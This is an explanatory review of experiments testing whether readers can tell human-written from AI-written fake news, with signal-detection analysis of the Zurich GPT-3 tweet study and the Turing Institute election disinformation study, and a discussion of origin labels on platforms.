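# Can people tell whether fake news was written by a human or an AI, and what follows for labels on social platforms

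## Background: who wrote it and whether it is true are separate questions

Fake news is fabricated or false material that someone presents as news or fact. People have always been able to write it, and since about 2019 language models have been able to as well, in seconds and in almost any style. These are computer programs that learn to produce text from large collections of it. To test whether readers can tell the difference, researchers show them posts or articles, some written by people and some by a model, and ask which is which. Most readers do little better than chance. People now use this finding to argue that social platforms should label AI-written text, since readers cannot identify it themselves.

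Scholars often avoid the phrase "fake news". In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) use "misinformation" for any false or misleading claim and reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods spread to deceive. Fake news in the broad sense includes both, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

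### Two questions about one post

A reader can ask of any post whether a person or an AI wrote it, and can ask whether it is true. The answer to the first question is a source judgement, the answer to the second a truth judgement. Suppose that a town council closes a bridge for two weeks of repairs. Four posts about it might read like this:

| | A person wrote it | A language model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
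| **True** | "Elm St bridge shut from Monday, two weeks, council just confirmed. Leave early!!" | "The council will close Elm Street bridge for two weeks of repairs from Monday. Drivers can use the ring road." |
| **False** | "My cousin works for the council. They're knocking the bridge down for good and keeping quiet till after the vote." | "BREAKING: Engineers have condemned Elm Street bridge. Leaked papers reveal a secret plan to demolish it after the election." |

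Fake news fills the bottom row and AI-written text fills the right-hand column, so only one cell contains both. The model's notice about the ring road is accurate, while the cousin's rumour is false and was written without AI. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) points out that an experiment does not separate the two questions if it offers readers only the answers "real" and "fake", because a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not false, yet "fake" seems to fit it. Readers can score very differently when the questions are separate. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023), the same readers answered both questions about the same tweets, and they judged truth well but source at about the level of guessing.

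Some texts don't fit neatly into the columns. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) allows for texts that mix human and AI writing, such as a person's draft that a model has polished. Most of the experiments use only texts with one clear origin.

### Why "percent correct" misleads

If one in ten posts in a feed is written by AI, a reader who judges every post to be human-written will be right 90% of the time but will catch none of the AI posts.

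Two separate rates expose her. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI-written items that a reader calls AI-written. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human-written items that the reader calls AI-written. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share correct on AI items, which is H, and the share correct on human items, which is 1 − F:

balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

For the unsuspecting reader, both H and F are zero, so her balanced accuracy is (0 + 1 − 0) / 2, or 50%, the same as guessing by coin flip. The proportion of AI posts in the feed does not affect this result.

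Counting hits alone would mislead in the other direction. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, make the point about truth judgements: someone who calls every article fake will catch every fake article. Their remedy is signal detection theory, a method that psychologists first used to study perception. It assumes that each text leaves the reader with some impression, here of how machine-like it is. Impressions of AI texts scatter around one average and impressions of human texts around another. Sensitivity, written d', is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations:

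d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A proportion of one half gives 0, larger proportions give positive values, and smaller ones give negative values. A d' of zero means that the reader does not tell the two kinds of text apart at all.

Response bias is a reader's tendency to favour one answer regardless of the item. In the theory, it depends on how machine-like a text must seem before the reader answers "AI". It is usually measured as c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2. When AI-written texts are the target, a positive c indicates a bias towards answering "human".

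A reader who catches 70% of the AI posts and mistakes 30% of the human ones for AI has H = 0.70 and F = 0.30. Balanced accuracy is (0.70 + 1 − 0.30) / 2, or 70%. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d' is about 1.05 and c is zero. A more cautious reader, with H = 0.50 and F = 0.15, has almost the same d', about 1.04, because she tells the two kinds of post apart about as well. But she is less willing to call a post AI, so her c is about 0.52, and her balanced accuracy is 67.5%. On the feed with one AI post in ten, the first reader gets 70% of posts right, while the unsuspecting reader gets 90% right with no skill.

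In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers showed a modest ability to tell AI-altered posts from human ones and a clear reluctance to answer "AI", although their raw accuracy of 49.1% over 856 judgements looks like guessing. The raw figure is misleading because 13.2% of the answers were "don't know" and three quarters of the judgements concerned posts that a model had altered, so anyone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%. Readers called the altered posts AI 276 times and human 275 times, and they called the human posts AI 48 times and human 144 times. Leaving out the "don't knows", they answered "AI" in about 50% of judgements of altered posts (H) and 25% of judgements of human posts (F), which gives a balanced accuracy of about 63% and a d' of roughly 0.68.

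*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) reports a d' of 0.87 for text-only social media posts and 2.83 for posts with text and pictures, where a mismatch between the two often revealed the use of AI. A reader with no bias toward answering "human" or "AI" would be right about 67% of the time at a d' of 0.87 and about 92% of the time at 2.83.

Many studies publish only one of the two rates these formulas need. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers correctly identified the origin of 44.6% of true AI-written texts and 58.6% of false ones. They were better at judging whether the texts were true, at 65.8% and 75.1%. The gap between the origin figures may mean that AI falsehoods are easier to detect, or that readers are more likely to say "AI" about anything that sounds wrong, including human falsehoods. Both figures are hit rates, so distinguishing these explanations requires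 the false-alarm rates for true and false human texts. The same caution applies to humanness, the measure that Williams and colleagues use, which is the share of judgements in which readers call an item human-written. A humanness of 60% for a model's posts means little without the figure for posts by people.

The same arithmetic applies to truth judgements, with "false" and "true" in place of "AI" and "human". Truth judgements have an added complication, because readers accept claims that suit their views more easily than claims that do not. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) call this myside bias in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*.

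### The first experiments

Early research on this question used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019 and at first released only in part for fear of misuse. For *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Brundage gave it the first one or two sentences of a New York Times report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They threw out the versions with glaring errors, then showed each American reader either the original or one of the remaining imitations. They conclude in the abstract that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" AI text from human text. But the survey questions, printed in their *Appendix* (2020), show that in this experiment and the next they asked readers how credible the story was and whether they would share it, not who had written it. In a third experiment, they stopped screening the stories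 by hand, and GPT-2's stories still averaged between 6.65 and 6.93 on a ten-point credibility index, depending on the size of the model. When the researchers asked readers what they had in mind, the answers that OpenAI printed in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) were mostly about truth. One reader said a story "seemed very well researched", and another said a story did not sound like something Donald Trump would do. Kreps and McCain added in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers could spot grammatical and factual errors and still find a story believable. These results are good evidence that GPT-2 could write believable news, but only indirect evidence about whether readers can tell who wrote it.

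*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger model than GPT-2, tested whether readers could tell who wrote a news article. About 80 Americans per model read short articles, some by journalists and some by the model, and rated each on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy on GPT-3's articles of about 200 words was 52%. GPT-3 then wrote its own versions of 12 Reuters articles, averaging 498 words, and accuracy was again 52% (95% confidence interval 48% to 57%). Readers reached 88% with a deliberately bad model, so they were paying attention. The 52% figure excludes "I don't know" answers, about a tenth of the total, and doesn't show separately how often readers recognized machine text and how often they mistook human text for it. In *All That's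 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 participants each judged five stories, news articles or recipes. They were right 57.9% of the time when comparing GPT-2 with human writing, and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3. They recognized only 37% of GPT-3's news articles as machine-written, and about two thirds of all answers in the GPT-3 groups were "human", although half the texts came from the machine. Training had helped with GPT-2. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) cites an earlier result in which trained raters reached 71.4% at best on a mid-sized version of that model.

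### Labels, provenance data and the argument for them

An origin label is a visible notice that someone made or altered content with AI, whether or not the content is true. A warning label is a visible notice that content is false or may mislead, however it was made, such as the fact-checking notices on news headlines in the experiments of *Trust It or Not*. In the table of bridge posts, complete labelling would put origin labels on the right-hand column and warning labels on the bottom row. The model's accurate notice would get only an origin label, the cousin's rumour only a warning label, and the "BREAKING" post both.

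Researchers have not always separated the question of who wrote a story from whether it is true. In their second experiment, Kreps and colleagues placed a disclaimer above some of the GPT-2 stories. It opened with a warning about "false or misleading information" and ended by mentioning "AI-generated content", along with doctored images and false attributions. If readers trusted a story less after reading the disclaimer, there is no way to tell which part of it caused the change.

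Provenance data is machine-readable information, attached to a file, that records how someone made it. One form is Content Credentials, which use a technical standard called C2PA to attach a verifiable history to content when it is created. Another is a watermark, which for text is a subtle pattern in the writing that an ordinary reader will not notice. Anyone with the right key can check for the pattern (Fortune, 2025), but the method depends on the cooperation of the companies that sell the models, so a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. Provenance data is invisible by default, and a platform has to read it and decide whether to turn it into an origin label. Even a flawless record of how a post was made does not show whether the post is true.

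The argument that platforms should label AI-written posts because people cannot recognise them resembles one in the research. Loth and colleagues conclude from their readers' failure to tell the difference that detection by users is not a viable defence, and they recommend provenance data as a more scalable one. But the premise that people cannot tell describes untrained readers. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. Even if nobody could tell, labelling would be justified only if platforms could reliably find AI-written posts and the label helped readers with something that matters to them. With fake news, that is mostly whether to believe the post.

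Readers cannot reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a post, so an origin label would give them new information, though not necessarily useful information. A reader who took "AI" to mean "false" would dismiss the model's correct notice about the ring road, and might trust the cousin's rumour a little more because it had no label.

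## The 2023 experiment with GPT-3 tweets

In the autumn of 2022, Spitale and two colleagues at the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics showed 697 people a series of tweets and asked whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it. They published the results in *Science Advances* in June 2023. Because the same people answered both questions about the same tweets, the experiment shows whether people who fail to recognise the author also fail to recognise a falsehood.

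### Eleven topics, 220 tweets

The researchers chose 11 topics that attract false claims: climate change, vaccine safety, evolution, COVID-19, mask safety, vaccines and autism, homeopathy for cancer, the flat Earth, 5G and COVID-19, antibiotics for viral infections, and the idea that COVID-19 is just influenza. For each topic, they asked GPT-3 for accurate and false tweets, with instructions such as "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real". They also searched Twitter for recent tweets by real users. Spitale and Germani then independently rated the tweets as true or false and used only those on which they agreed. Each topic had five true and five false tweets by people, and five true and five false tweets by GPT-3.

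GPT-3 produced accurate tweets in 99 of the 101 attempts where the researchers requested them, but false tweets in only 80 of 102. The researchers left out the failures, so the false tweets in the study had all passed a human check. This is realistic enough, since anyone running a disinformation campaign could also discard the failures.

The researchers recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements, which cost €492 in total. An advertisement for the pilot version was titled "True or False? Organic or synthetic?" and invited people to test themselves. Each respondent saw 11 tweets, one per topic, chosen at random and formatted like screenshots with invented user names. The researchers promised everyone a score at the end, and few people dropped out. They received 869 responses and removed 157 that were incomplete and 15 that were completed too quickly to be serious.

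That leaves about 7,700 answers to each question, or about 35 per tweet. But the average reader saw fewer than three tweets of each kind, so the experiment measures readers as a group. It could not have identified a few people who were especially good at recognizing machine text.

### Source judgements

The table gives the average results for the four kinds of tweet. The "Called AI-written" column is calculated from the source scores. For example, if 67% of answers about true human tweets were correct, the other 33% were "AI".

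| Tweets | Correct on source | Called AI-written | Correct on truth | Seconds to judge truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 0.67 | 33% | 0.72 | 29.1 |
| False, by a person | 0.60 | 40% | 0.92 | 23.3 |
| True, by GPT-3 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.84 | 21.0 |
| False, by GPT-3 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.89 | 19.9 |

The false tweets alone are enough to show what happened. Readers correctly attributed 60% of the human falsehoods to a person, which looks like a modest talent for recognising people. They attributed only 40% of GPT-3's falsehoods to an AI. In the terms of the previous section, the hit rate H is 0.40, and the false-alarm rate F is 1 − 0.60, also 0.40. So

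d' = z(0.40) − z(0.40) = 0

and balanced accuracy is exactly 50%. Readers said "human" 60% of the time whoever had written the tweet, and that habit earned them a good score on human tweets and a bad one on GPT-3's. Their response bias, c, was about 0.25 towards "human". For the true tweets, H is 0.34 and F is 0.33, which gives a d' of about 0.03 and a stronger bias of 0.43.

Readers suspected AI more often when a tweet was false, but this did not help them identify the author. They called about a third of the true tweets AI-written and 40% of the false ones, and these shares were almost the same whether a person or GPT-3 had written the tweet. The same tendency may be why readers in *Interrupting the Chain* recognized more false AI texts than true ones.

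The supplement to Spitale and colleagues' preprint shows the same tendency in individual tweets. It lists 15 GPT-3 tweets that more than three quarters of readers thought a human had written, and 12 of them are true. One of the three false ones reads "The earth is flat because it's easier to draw that way!" Only one human tweet, a clumsy advertisement for homeopathy full of hashtags, was mistaken for AI writing by that many readers.

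In an interview with Dolan (2023) for *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media*, Germani said that participants were often more inclined to think a human had written GPT-3's tweets than real people's tweets. He called this the study's most surprising discovery. The averages do not support his claim, since readers judged 63% of the tweets in each group to be written by humans.

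Readers took about 26 seconds to judge whether a human tweet was true and about 20 seconds for a GPT-3 tweet of the same length, probably because GPT-3's writing was plainer. They did not use this difference to guess correctly whether a human or GPT-3 had written a tweet.

### Truth judgements

The same people were good at judging whether tweets were true. They recognised 92% of the human falsehoods and 89% of GPT-3's, so 8% of readers believed a typical human falsehood and 11% believed one of GPT-3's. The claim that AI disinforms better rests on this three-point gap. Williams and colleagues report the result as implying that the model was better at misinforming people. The University of Zurich's press release for the study, *GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better*, uses the phrase "highly persuasive disinformation", which is strong for tweets that nearly nine in ten readers rejected.

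Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is small and that a large sample can make small differences statistically significant, but they argue that small differences matter when the volume of posts is huge. That is fair in principle if the difference holds for other tweets, but the evidence for that is weaker. The reported p-value of 0.0032 comes from comparing readers' scores. It suggests that new readers would show the same gap on these tweets, but it doesn't establish whether the gap would appear with a new set of tweets. When the researchers instead compared the average scores of individual tweets, they found no significant difference between human and GPT-3 tweets, with true and false tweets combined.

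Two tweets may account for most of the gap. The supplement lists only two false tweets that more than three quarters of readers believed. Both say, in almost the same words, that wearing a mask "may give you a false sense of security" and keep you from taking necessary precautions. The list doesn't show who wrote them, but GPT-3 may have written both, because they look like two answers to the same instruction and its falsehoods about masks were unusually hard to recognise. If it did, its other 53 false tweets convinced no more than about 9% of readers on average, compared with 8% for false tweets written by people. The mask claim is also a hedged guess about behaviour, and is much less clearly false than the claim that the Earth is flat.

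The gap for true tweets is larger. Readers accepted 84% of GPT-3's and 72% of people's. Together with the results for false tweets, this means that readers found GPT-3 somewhat more believable whether or not it was right. If anything, they were also slightly better at telling its true tweets from its false ones. With "false" as the target, people's tweets give a hit rate of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 0.28, for a d' of about 1.99. GPT-3's tweets give rates of 0.89 and 0.16, for a d' of about 2.22.

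Part of the reason may be that real tweets are messy. One true tweet that most readers marked as disinformation begins by thanking somebody, then mentions a stepmother who died of cancer "after trusting all this stuff". It is evidently a reply, and without the rest of the conversation a reader has to work out which side its author is on. GPT-3 wrote self-contained explanations because the researchers asked it to. They note that it would be fairer to compare GPT-3 with a public health body, whose staff write to be understood.

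The high truth scores are also partly due to the topics. Most adults already have a view on whether the Earth is flat or vaccines cause autism, and can judge a tweet about either from memory. They have nothing in memory to compare with a false report that the council has condemned a local bridge. The experiment shows that people can reject familiar falsehoods without knowing who wrote them, but it did not test new falsehoods or measure whether readers would share what they believed.

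### The fall in confidence

Before the quiz, respondents rated how easy they would find each task, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). They rated both tasks again after the last tweet but before seeing their scores. The average rose from 3.05 to 3.49 for recognising disinformation but fell from 2.69 to 1.70 for recognising AI text. The researchers had predicted that both would rise.

They explain the fall with resignation theory, which holds that people who face a lot of information they cannot easily assess become discouraged, stop evaluating it critically, and rely on simple cues such as the emotions it arouses. If that is right, a flood of AI text would also make people more careless about truth, which is worrying.

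The authors mention several less dramatic explanations. Respondents may have noticed that there was no reliable marker to look for. They may have underestimated GPT-3 beforehand, since hardly anyone had used such a model when the survey ran in October and November 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that period. The quiz may also have made them warier of all the tweets, including the human ones. The authors also consider the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves, but they set it aside because some researchers regard it as a statistical artefact.

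The simplest explanation is that respondents realized how hard the task was. They were guessing, and afterwards they said it was very hard. They saw only 11 tweets, which is not a large amount of information, and their confidence in judging truth rose over those tweets. That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had given up on critical evaluation.

The change in readers' confidence about recognizing AI text was unrelated to their scores on that task (a correlation of 0.01), whereas readers who were better at judging truth tended to gain more confidence in doing so (0.27). This difference settles little about resignation. If nobody can tell AI text from human text, differences in score are mostly luck, and no theory implies that confidence should follow them. To test resignation, researchers would need to measure effort, for instance whether people hurry or examine claims less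 carefully after a run of texts they cannot place. Spitale and colleagues measured confidence instead, and only at the beginning and the end.

A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that struggling with the task steadily wears down people's confidence. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants who received no feedback picked the human passage 55.4% of the time, and their confidence showed no clear trend over the session. They made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. Participants who learned after every pair whether they had been right reached 65.1%, and their confidence was justified when they had it. The experiment is only loosely comparable with the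 Zurich one, because it asked about confidence in each answer rather than in the task overall, nearly all its participants had degrees, and choosing between two passages is easier than judging one alone.

### How far the result carries

Respondents saw tweets without the accounts behind them, so the score of 50% reflects only how well they could judge a single tweet by its text. On a real platform, readers can also check the profile picture, earlier posts, and whether the account posts every few minutes through the night. Any of these might give away an automated account even if the text does not. They could also mislead, since whoever runs a fake account can give it a plausible history.

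The sample was self-selected. People who click on an advertisement for a quiz about AI and misinformation are probably more interested in the subject than most, and these respondents were mostly well-educated English speakers, many of them between 42 and 76. Such a group might be better than average at judging whether tweets were true, and the supplement reports slightly higher truth scores among people with more education. Self-selection is less likely to explain the d' of zero for telling human tweets from AI ones, because interested volunteers should be more likely than most people to notice a difference. Respondents between 18 and 41 did slightly better at identifying the source than older ones.

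The evidence is mixed on whether models newer than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, are harder to spot. The overview of earlier work in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* says that readers were often close to chance with GPT-3's successors too, particularly readers who seldom used such models. But in *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had 250 people judge tweets on contested topics such as abortion and Brexit, and those who saw GPT-4o's tweets alongside human ones were right 61.2% of the time. GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and included emojis throughout. When Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 2,000 real tweets, accuracy was 53.9%. Fine-tuning the models in their study cost between three cents and $26 each.

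How human a tweet looks therefore depends on how someone uses the model as well as how old the model is. Tweets that a careless user produces with a newer model may be easier to detect than GPT-3's were in 2022, but someone running an influence campaign has good reason to spend the $26.

### The advice the researchers drew

Spitale and colleagues propose that GPT-3 write messages for public health campaigns and trained people check them. Their data partly support this. Readers understood GPT-3's true tweets faster than human ones and believed them more often, while GPT-3 was poor at checking and recognised only 64% of accurate human tweets as accurate. But the experiment compared GPT-3's writing with that of random Twitter users and included no trained checkers, so a health agency that already employs good writers can learn little from it.

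The researchers also want developers to control what goes into training data, because GPT-3 complied with some requests for falsehoods more often than others. It wrote the requested falsehoods about climate change in all ten attempts, but those linking vaccines to autism in only three of ten. The researchers infer that the training data contained more debunking of the autism claim. That is plausible, but they did not examine the data or compare models trained on different collections, so the recommendation is based on a guess about the cause.

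Their most drastic suggestion is to restrict access to such models, for example by licensing them only to trusted users, until there are efficient ways of identifying disinformation. Readers with no special training identified about nine in ten of the falsehoods, so the truth scores don't justify such a restriction, though the source scores may seem to. In the press release, Biller-Andorno called for "proactive regulation" but didn't say which rules she had in mind.

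In *The Dual Nature of AI in Information Dissemination*, Germani, Spitale and Biller-Andorno (2024) recommend a longer list of measures, including public training data, moderation of model output, identity checks for users, built-in fact-checking tools and better teaching of information literacy. They concede that controls on commercial models are useless against people who run their own. Teaching does not have this weakness, and they argue that judging a claim takes the same skill whether a person or a machine wrote it. Of their recommendations, teaching fits the experiment best, because readers could usually tell whether a tweet was true even though they could not tell who had written it. However, the experiment did not test teaching, and the link it found between education and truth scores was small.

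Neither paper recommends origin labels. A perfect label would have raised readers' scores for identifying the source from 50% to 100%, but it would not have helped them tell true tweets from false ones, because the researchers used equal numbers of true and false tweets from each source. In a real feed, a label could help with that if AI-written posts were false more or less often than human ones. The experiment cannot show whether they are, because the researchers fixed those proportions.

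## Thirteen models and British election disinformation

The Zurich experiment tested one model on health and science claims that most adults had already heard, while Williams and colleagues tested 13 models on invented political news. Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They recruited 2,340 people in the UK between March and June 2024, finishing about four weeks before that year's general election.

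### Sixty texts by a model, sixty by people

The researchers ran three experiments with 780 participants each. Two used a false story about an unnamed MP misusing campaign funds, with social media texts in the voice of left-wing users in one experiment and right-wing users in the other. The third used a false report that the date of a local vote in Vauxhall, in south London, had changed. Its social media texts were in the voice of right-wing users, and all its participants lived in London.

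Each experiment used four kinds of text: the first two sentences of a news article, the biography of an invented Twitter account, a post reacting to the news, and a reply agreeing with such a post. For each kind, participants saw 15 items written by one model and 15 written by people, in random order, and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one. Each person therefore made 120 judgements, compared with 11 in the Zurich study. About 60 people were assigned to each model in each experiment, so each model's texts received roughly 3,600 judgements per experiment.

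Williams and colleagues told participants in an information sheet, printed in their 2024 preprint, that everything they would read was misinformation and that AI might have written some of it. Participants therefore didn't have to judge what was true, and they couldn't use falsehood as a clue to the author, as the Zurich readers seem to have done when they suspected AI of writing the false tweets more often than the true ones.

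Another research team, who had a good general knowledge of the subject, wrote the human items using the same instructions the models were given. The study therefore compared models with researchers, both imitating partisan voters, and nobody in it judged posts by actual left-wing or right-wing users.

### Humanness and the 50% line

Williams and colleagues score each model by its humanness, the share of judgements in which participants called its items human. This equals one minus the hit rate. Nine of the 13 models scored above 50%. Meta's Llama 3 scored highest at 62%, followed by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. The two oldest models, GPT-2 and Google's T5, scored lowest.

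The abstract says the output of almost all the models released since 2022 is "indiscernible by human evaluators over 50% of the time". In the results, the researchers go further and take a score above 50% to mean that people cannot tell a model's texts from human ones. To support that conclusion, they would need to compare the model's score with the humanness score of the human-written items. The table shows what Llama 3's 62% would mean under three made-up scores for the human-written items.

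| Humanness of the model's items | Humanness of the human-written items | Balanced accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 75% | 56.5% | 0.37 |
| 62% | 62% | 50% | 0 |
| 62% | 55% | 46.5% | −0.18 |

In the first row, readers have some ability to spot the model, but a strong habit of answering "human" hides it. The same pattern appears in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), in which people chatted for five minutes with either a person or a program. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. Balanced accuracy was 56.5%, so despite the title, people could distinguish them slightly better than chance.

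The Turing Institute paper plots the humanness of its human-written items but does not give the figures. The counts behind the plots are in the study's public code repository, The Alan Turing Institute's *LLM Election Disinfo Paper*. According to the paper, only Llama 3 and Gemini scored higher on average than the human-written items shown beside them. For the other seven models above 50%, the human-written items must therefore have scored at least as high as the model's. This means participants in those groups called more than half of all the items human, which is a response bias. Some of these seven models may have passed 50% because of that bias, while participants still told their texts from human-written ones more often than chance.

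### What "above-human" means

Williams and colleagues call a score above-human when participants judge a model's items to be human-written more often than they do the items people actually wrote. In that case d' is negative and balanced accuracy is below 50%, as in the last row of the table. To score reliably below 50%, readers have to notice a real difference between the two kinds of text and misinterpret it, for instance by taking a clumsy sentence for a machine's. The paper's text doesn't give the size of the gap for Llama 3 or Gemini, and a small gap would be hard to tell from none.

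Conversation provides clearer evidence of the effect. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted with a person and a program at the same time and then chose which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. This design needs no separate baseline, because every judgement is a choice between the two. Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that models given the right prompts can show the same "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" as people.

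Whether a model scores above humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, asked 948 British people to rate answers attributed to panellists on *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme. Participants found GPT-4 Turbo's imitations more authentic than the panellists' real answers. But the real answers were transcripts of people thinking aloud on live television, and the participants didn't yet know that AI was involved. When they saw the real answer and the imitation side by side, the difference in authenticity shrank from a large effect to a weak one. In the Turing Institute study, the human texts came from researchers who had to write 15 versions of each text in somebody else's voice. A model that outscores them might not outscore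 an angry voter or a professional propagandist.

Human-written items scored lower when the model beside them scored higher, with a correlation of −0.92. Everyone in an experiment judged the same pool of human-written items, so the texts themselves can't explain this. Participants weren't told the proportion of AI items, but they probably guessed that it was about half. Someone who wants to answer "human" for 15 of 30 items, and does so for nine of the model's, has only six such answers left for the human-written ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their design partly explains the correlation, but they also think it may be a sign that AI text will undermine trust in sincere human writing. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because people scrolling through a feed have no reason to divide their answers evenly between "human" and "AI".

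The researchers suggest another measure that would take the baseline into account: the model-written share of all the items that participants call human. When there are equal numbers of human and model items, a share above 50% means the same as an above-human score. In the left-wing MP experiment, Gemma, Llama 2 and Gemini came second, third and fourth on humanness, but the alternative measure reverses their order.

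### Refusals that gave the model away

Some models refused some requests, and the researchers showed participants the refusals along with everything else. A refusal presented as a tweet is trivial to identify as AI-written. This affected Llama 2 and Gemma (a small Google model) most. Many of their items had very low humanness and many others had high humanness, with few in between.

Both models were more willing to write in a left-wing voice than a right-wing one, so refusals affected their scores differently in each experiment. In the left-wing MP experiment, where neither refused, the odds that a participant would call a Llama 2 item human were 3.2 times the odds for a GPT-2 item. In the right-wing experiment, they were only 0.62 times the GPT-2 odds. Llama 2 had the highest score of any model on news openings (61%), which the researchers requested without a political voice and which it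 never refused to write. Overall, though, it was probably the only model released since 2022 to score below 50%.

Average humanness across the 13 models was 53% for the left-wing MP texts and 48% for the right-wing ones. Refusals could explain most of this gap, so it may not show that models are worse at sounding right-wing. If refusals lowered the scores of Llama 2 and Gemma by 30 points each, the average would fall by nearly five points.

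Whether to count the refusals depends on the question. Williams and colleagues argue that a model that keeps refusing is of little use for a large campaign, which is a reason to count them. But anyone posting the texts would discard the refusals, just as the Zurich researchers discarded GPT-3's failures. Only the remaining texts matter for judging what readers can recognise, and without the refusals both models would have been among the highest scorers.

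### News openings, posts and local detail

Eleven of the 13 models had their highest humanness scores on the posts or the replies, but above-human scores were most common for the news openings. Participants must also have been quick to suspect that the human-written news openings were AI-written. The researchers attribute this to the fixed, polished style of news, which makes a journalist's sentence and a model's look much alike. A reader who takes polish as a sign of AI will then judge both to be AI-written.

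The models did worst on the London texts. Average humanness fell to 44%, and ten of the 13 models had their worst result there. The human-written items had their best result, and neither Llama 3 nor Gemini beat them. Eight models scored above the human-written items on at least one kind of text in the two MP experiments, but only two did in the London experiment. Old models could get local details badly wrong. One of GPT-2's tweets from a supposed Vauxhall resident is about voting in Pennsylvania.

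Local knowledge in a text may still reveal that a person wrote it, but the London experiment also differed from the others in its topic and participants. About three quarters of the Londoners had a university degree, compared with about 60% in the MP experiments, and they were younger and further to the left. Llama 2's refusals lowered the average here as well. A cleaner test would give the same readers the same story with and without the local detail.

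### Fifteen items from the same model

Each participant saw 60 texts from one model, so they could learn its patterns. A phrase that seems natural in one tweet suggests a machine when it appears in five. The researchers measured how much a model's items for the same task shared distinctive words. Models with more overlap had lower humanness, most clearly in the London experiment (a correlation of −0.65). In both right-wing experiments, but not the left-wing one, participants were also more likely to call an item human if it differed from the model's other items.

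Williams and colleagues reply that repetition could not have inflated any model's humanness score, since each model was compared only with the human-written items. That is true, but repetition could make a model seem less human than it would in ordinary use. The scores are probably too low for someone who comes across a single AI-written post in a feed and has nothing to compare it with. They are more accurate for someone who reads a long thread in which one model has written many of the replies.

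Most of the models wrote their 15 versions in one go, but GPT-2, T5, GPT-Neo and Flan-T5 could not follow that instruction, so the researchers asked each of them 15 separate times. This difference in procedure may explain some of the difference between old and new models.

### Age, politics and digital literacy

Participants' characteristics predicted little about their answers. Gender and education made no significant difference. Older participants were more likely to call AI-written items human only in the left-wing MP experiment, where the odds rose by 8% for each standard deviation of age. Participants further to the right were more likely to call AI-written items human in the two experiments with a right-wing voice, where the odds rose by 8% and 12% for each standard deviation on a scale of political views. Left-wing participants showed no matching tendency with left-wing texts. These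 effects are small. For example, if one participant calls half of the AI-written items human, a 12% increase in the odds means a similar participant one standard deviation further right would call about 53% of them human.

The analysis covers only judgements of AI-written items, so, like a humanness score without a baseline, it lacks a comparison with human-written ones. Right-wing participants may have been worse at spotting AI when it echoed their opinions, or they may have found any right-wing post more natural, including those written by people. The age result is ambiguous in the same way, and only 7% of participants in the MP experiments and 3% of the Londoners were 65 or over.

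The researchers also asked about digital literacy before the task. According to the preprint, between 21% and 24% of participants in each experiment rated as highly informed about technology. Neither version of the paper reports whether these participants were better at recognising AI text, and outsiders cannot work it out from the public files because the Institute withholds the participants' data for privacy reasons.

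Williams and colleagues infer from the wide differences in humanness among each model's items that the ability to recognise AI text "varies greatly between human participants". For Llama 3, 19% of items had a humanness of 75% or more, while every model had at least 12% of its items below 50%. These figures show variation between texts, which would appear even if all the participants were equally skilled.

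### Models from 2019 to 2024

Newer models generally scored higher, with a correlation of −0.82 between a model's age and its humanness. Much of this trend comes from the poor results of the oldest models, and it is much weaker among those released from late 2022 onwards. A November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4, which came out four months later, and so did Phi-2, a Microsoft model small enough to run on a personal computer. More capable models did not reliably sound more human when the researchers gave them a plain request and made no effort to improve the style.

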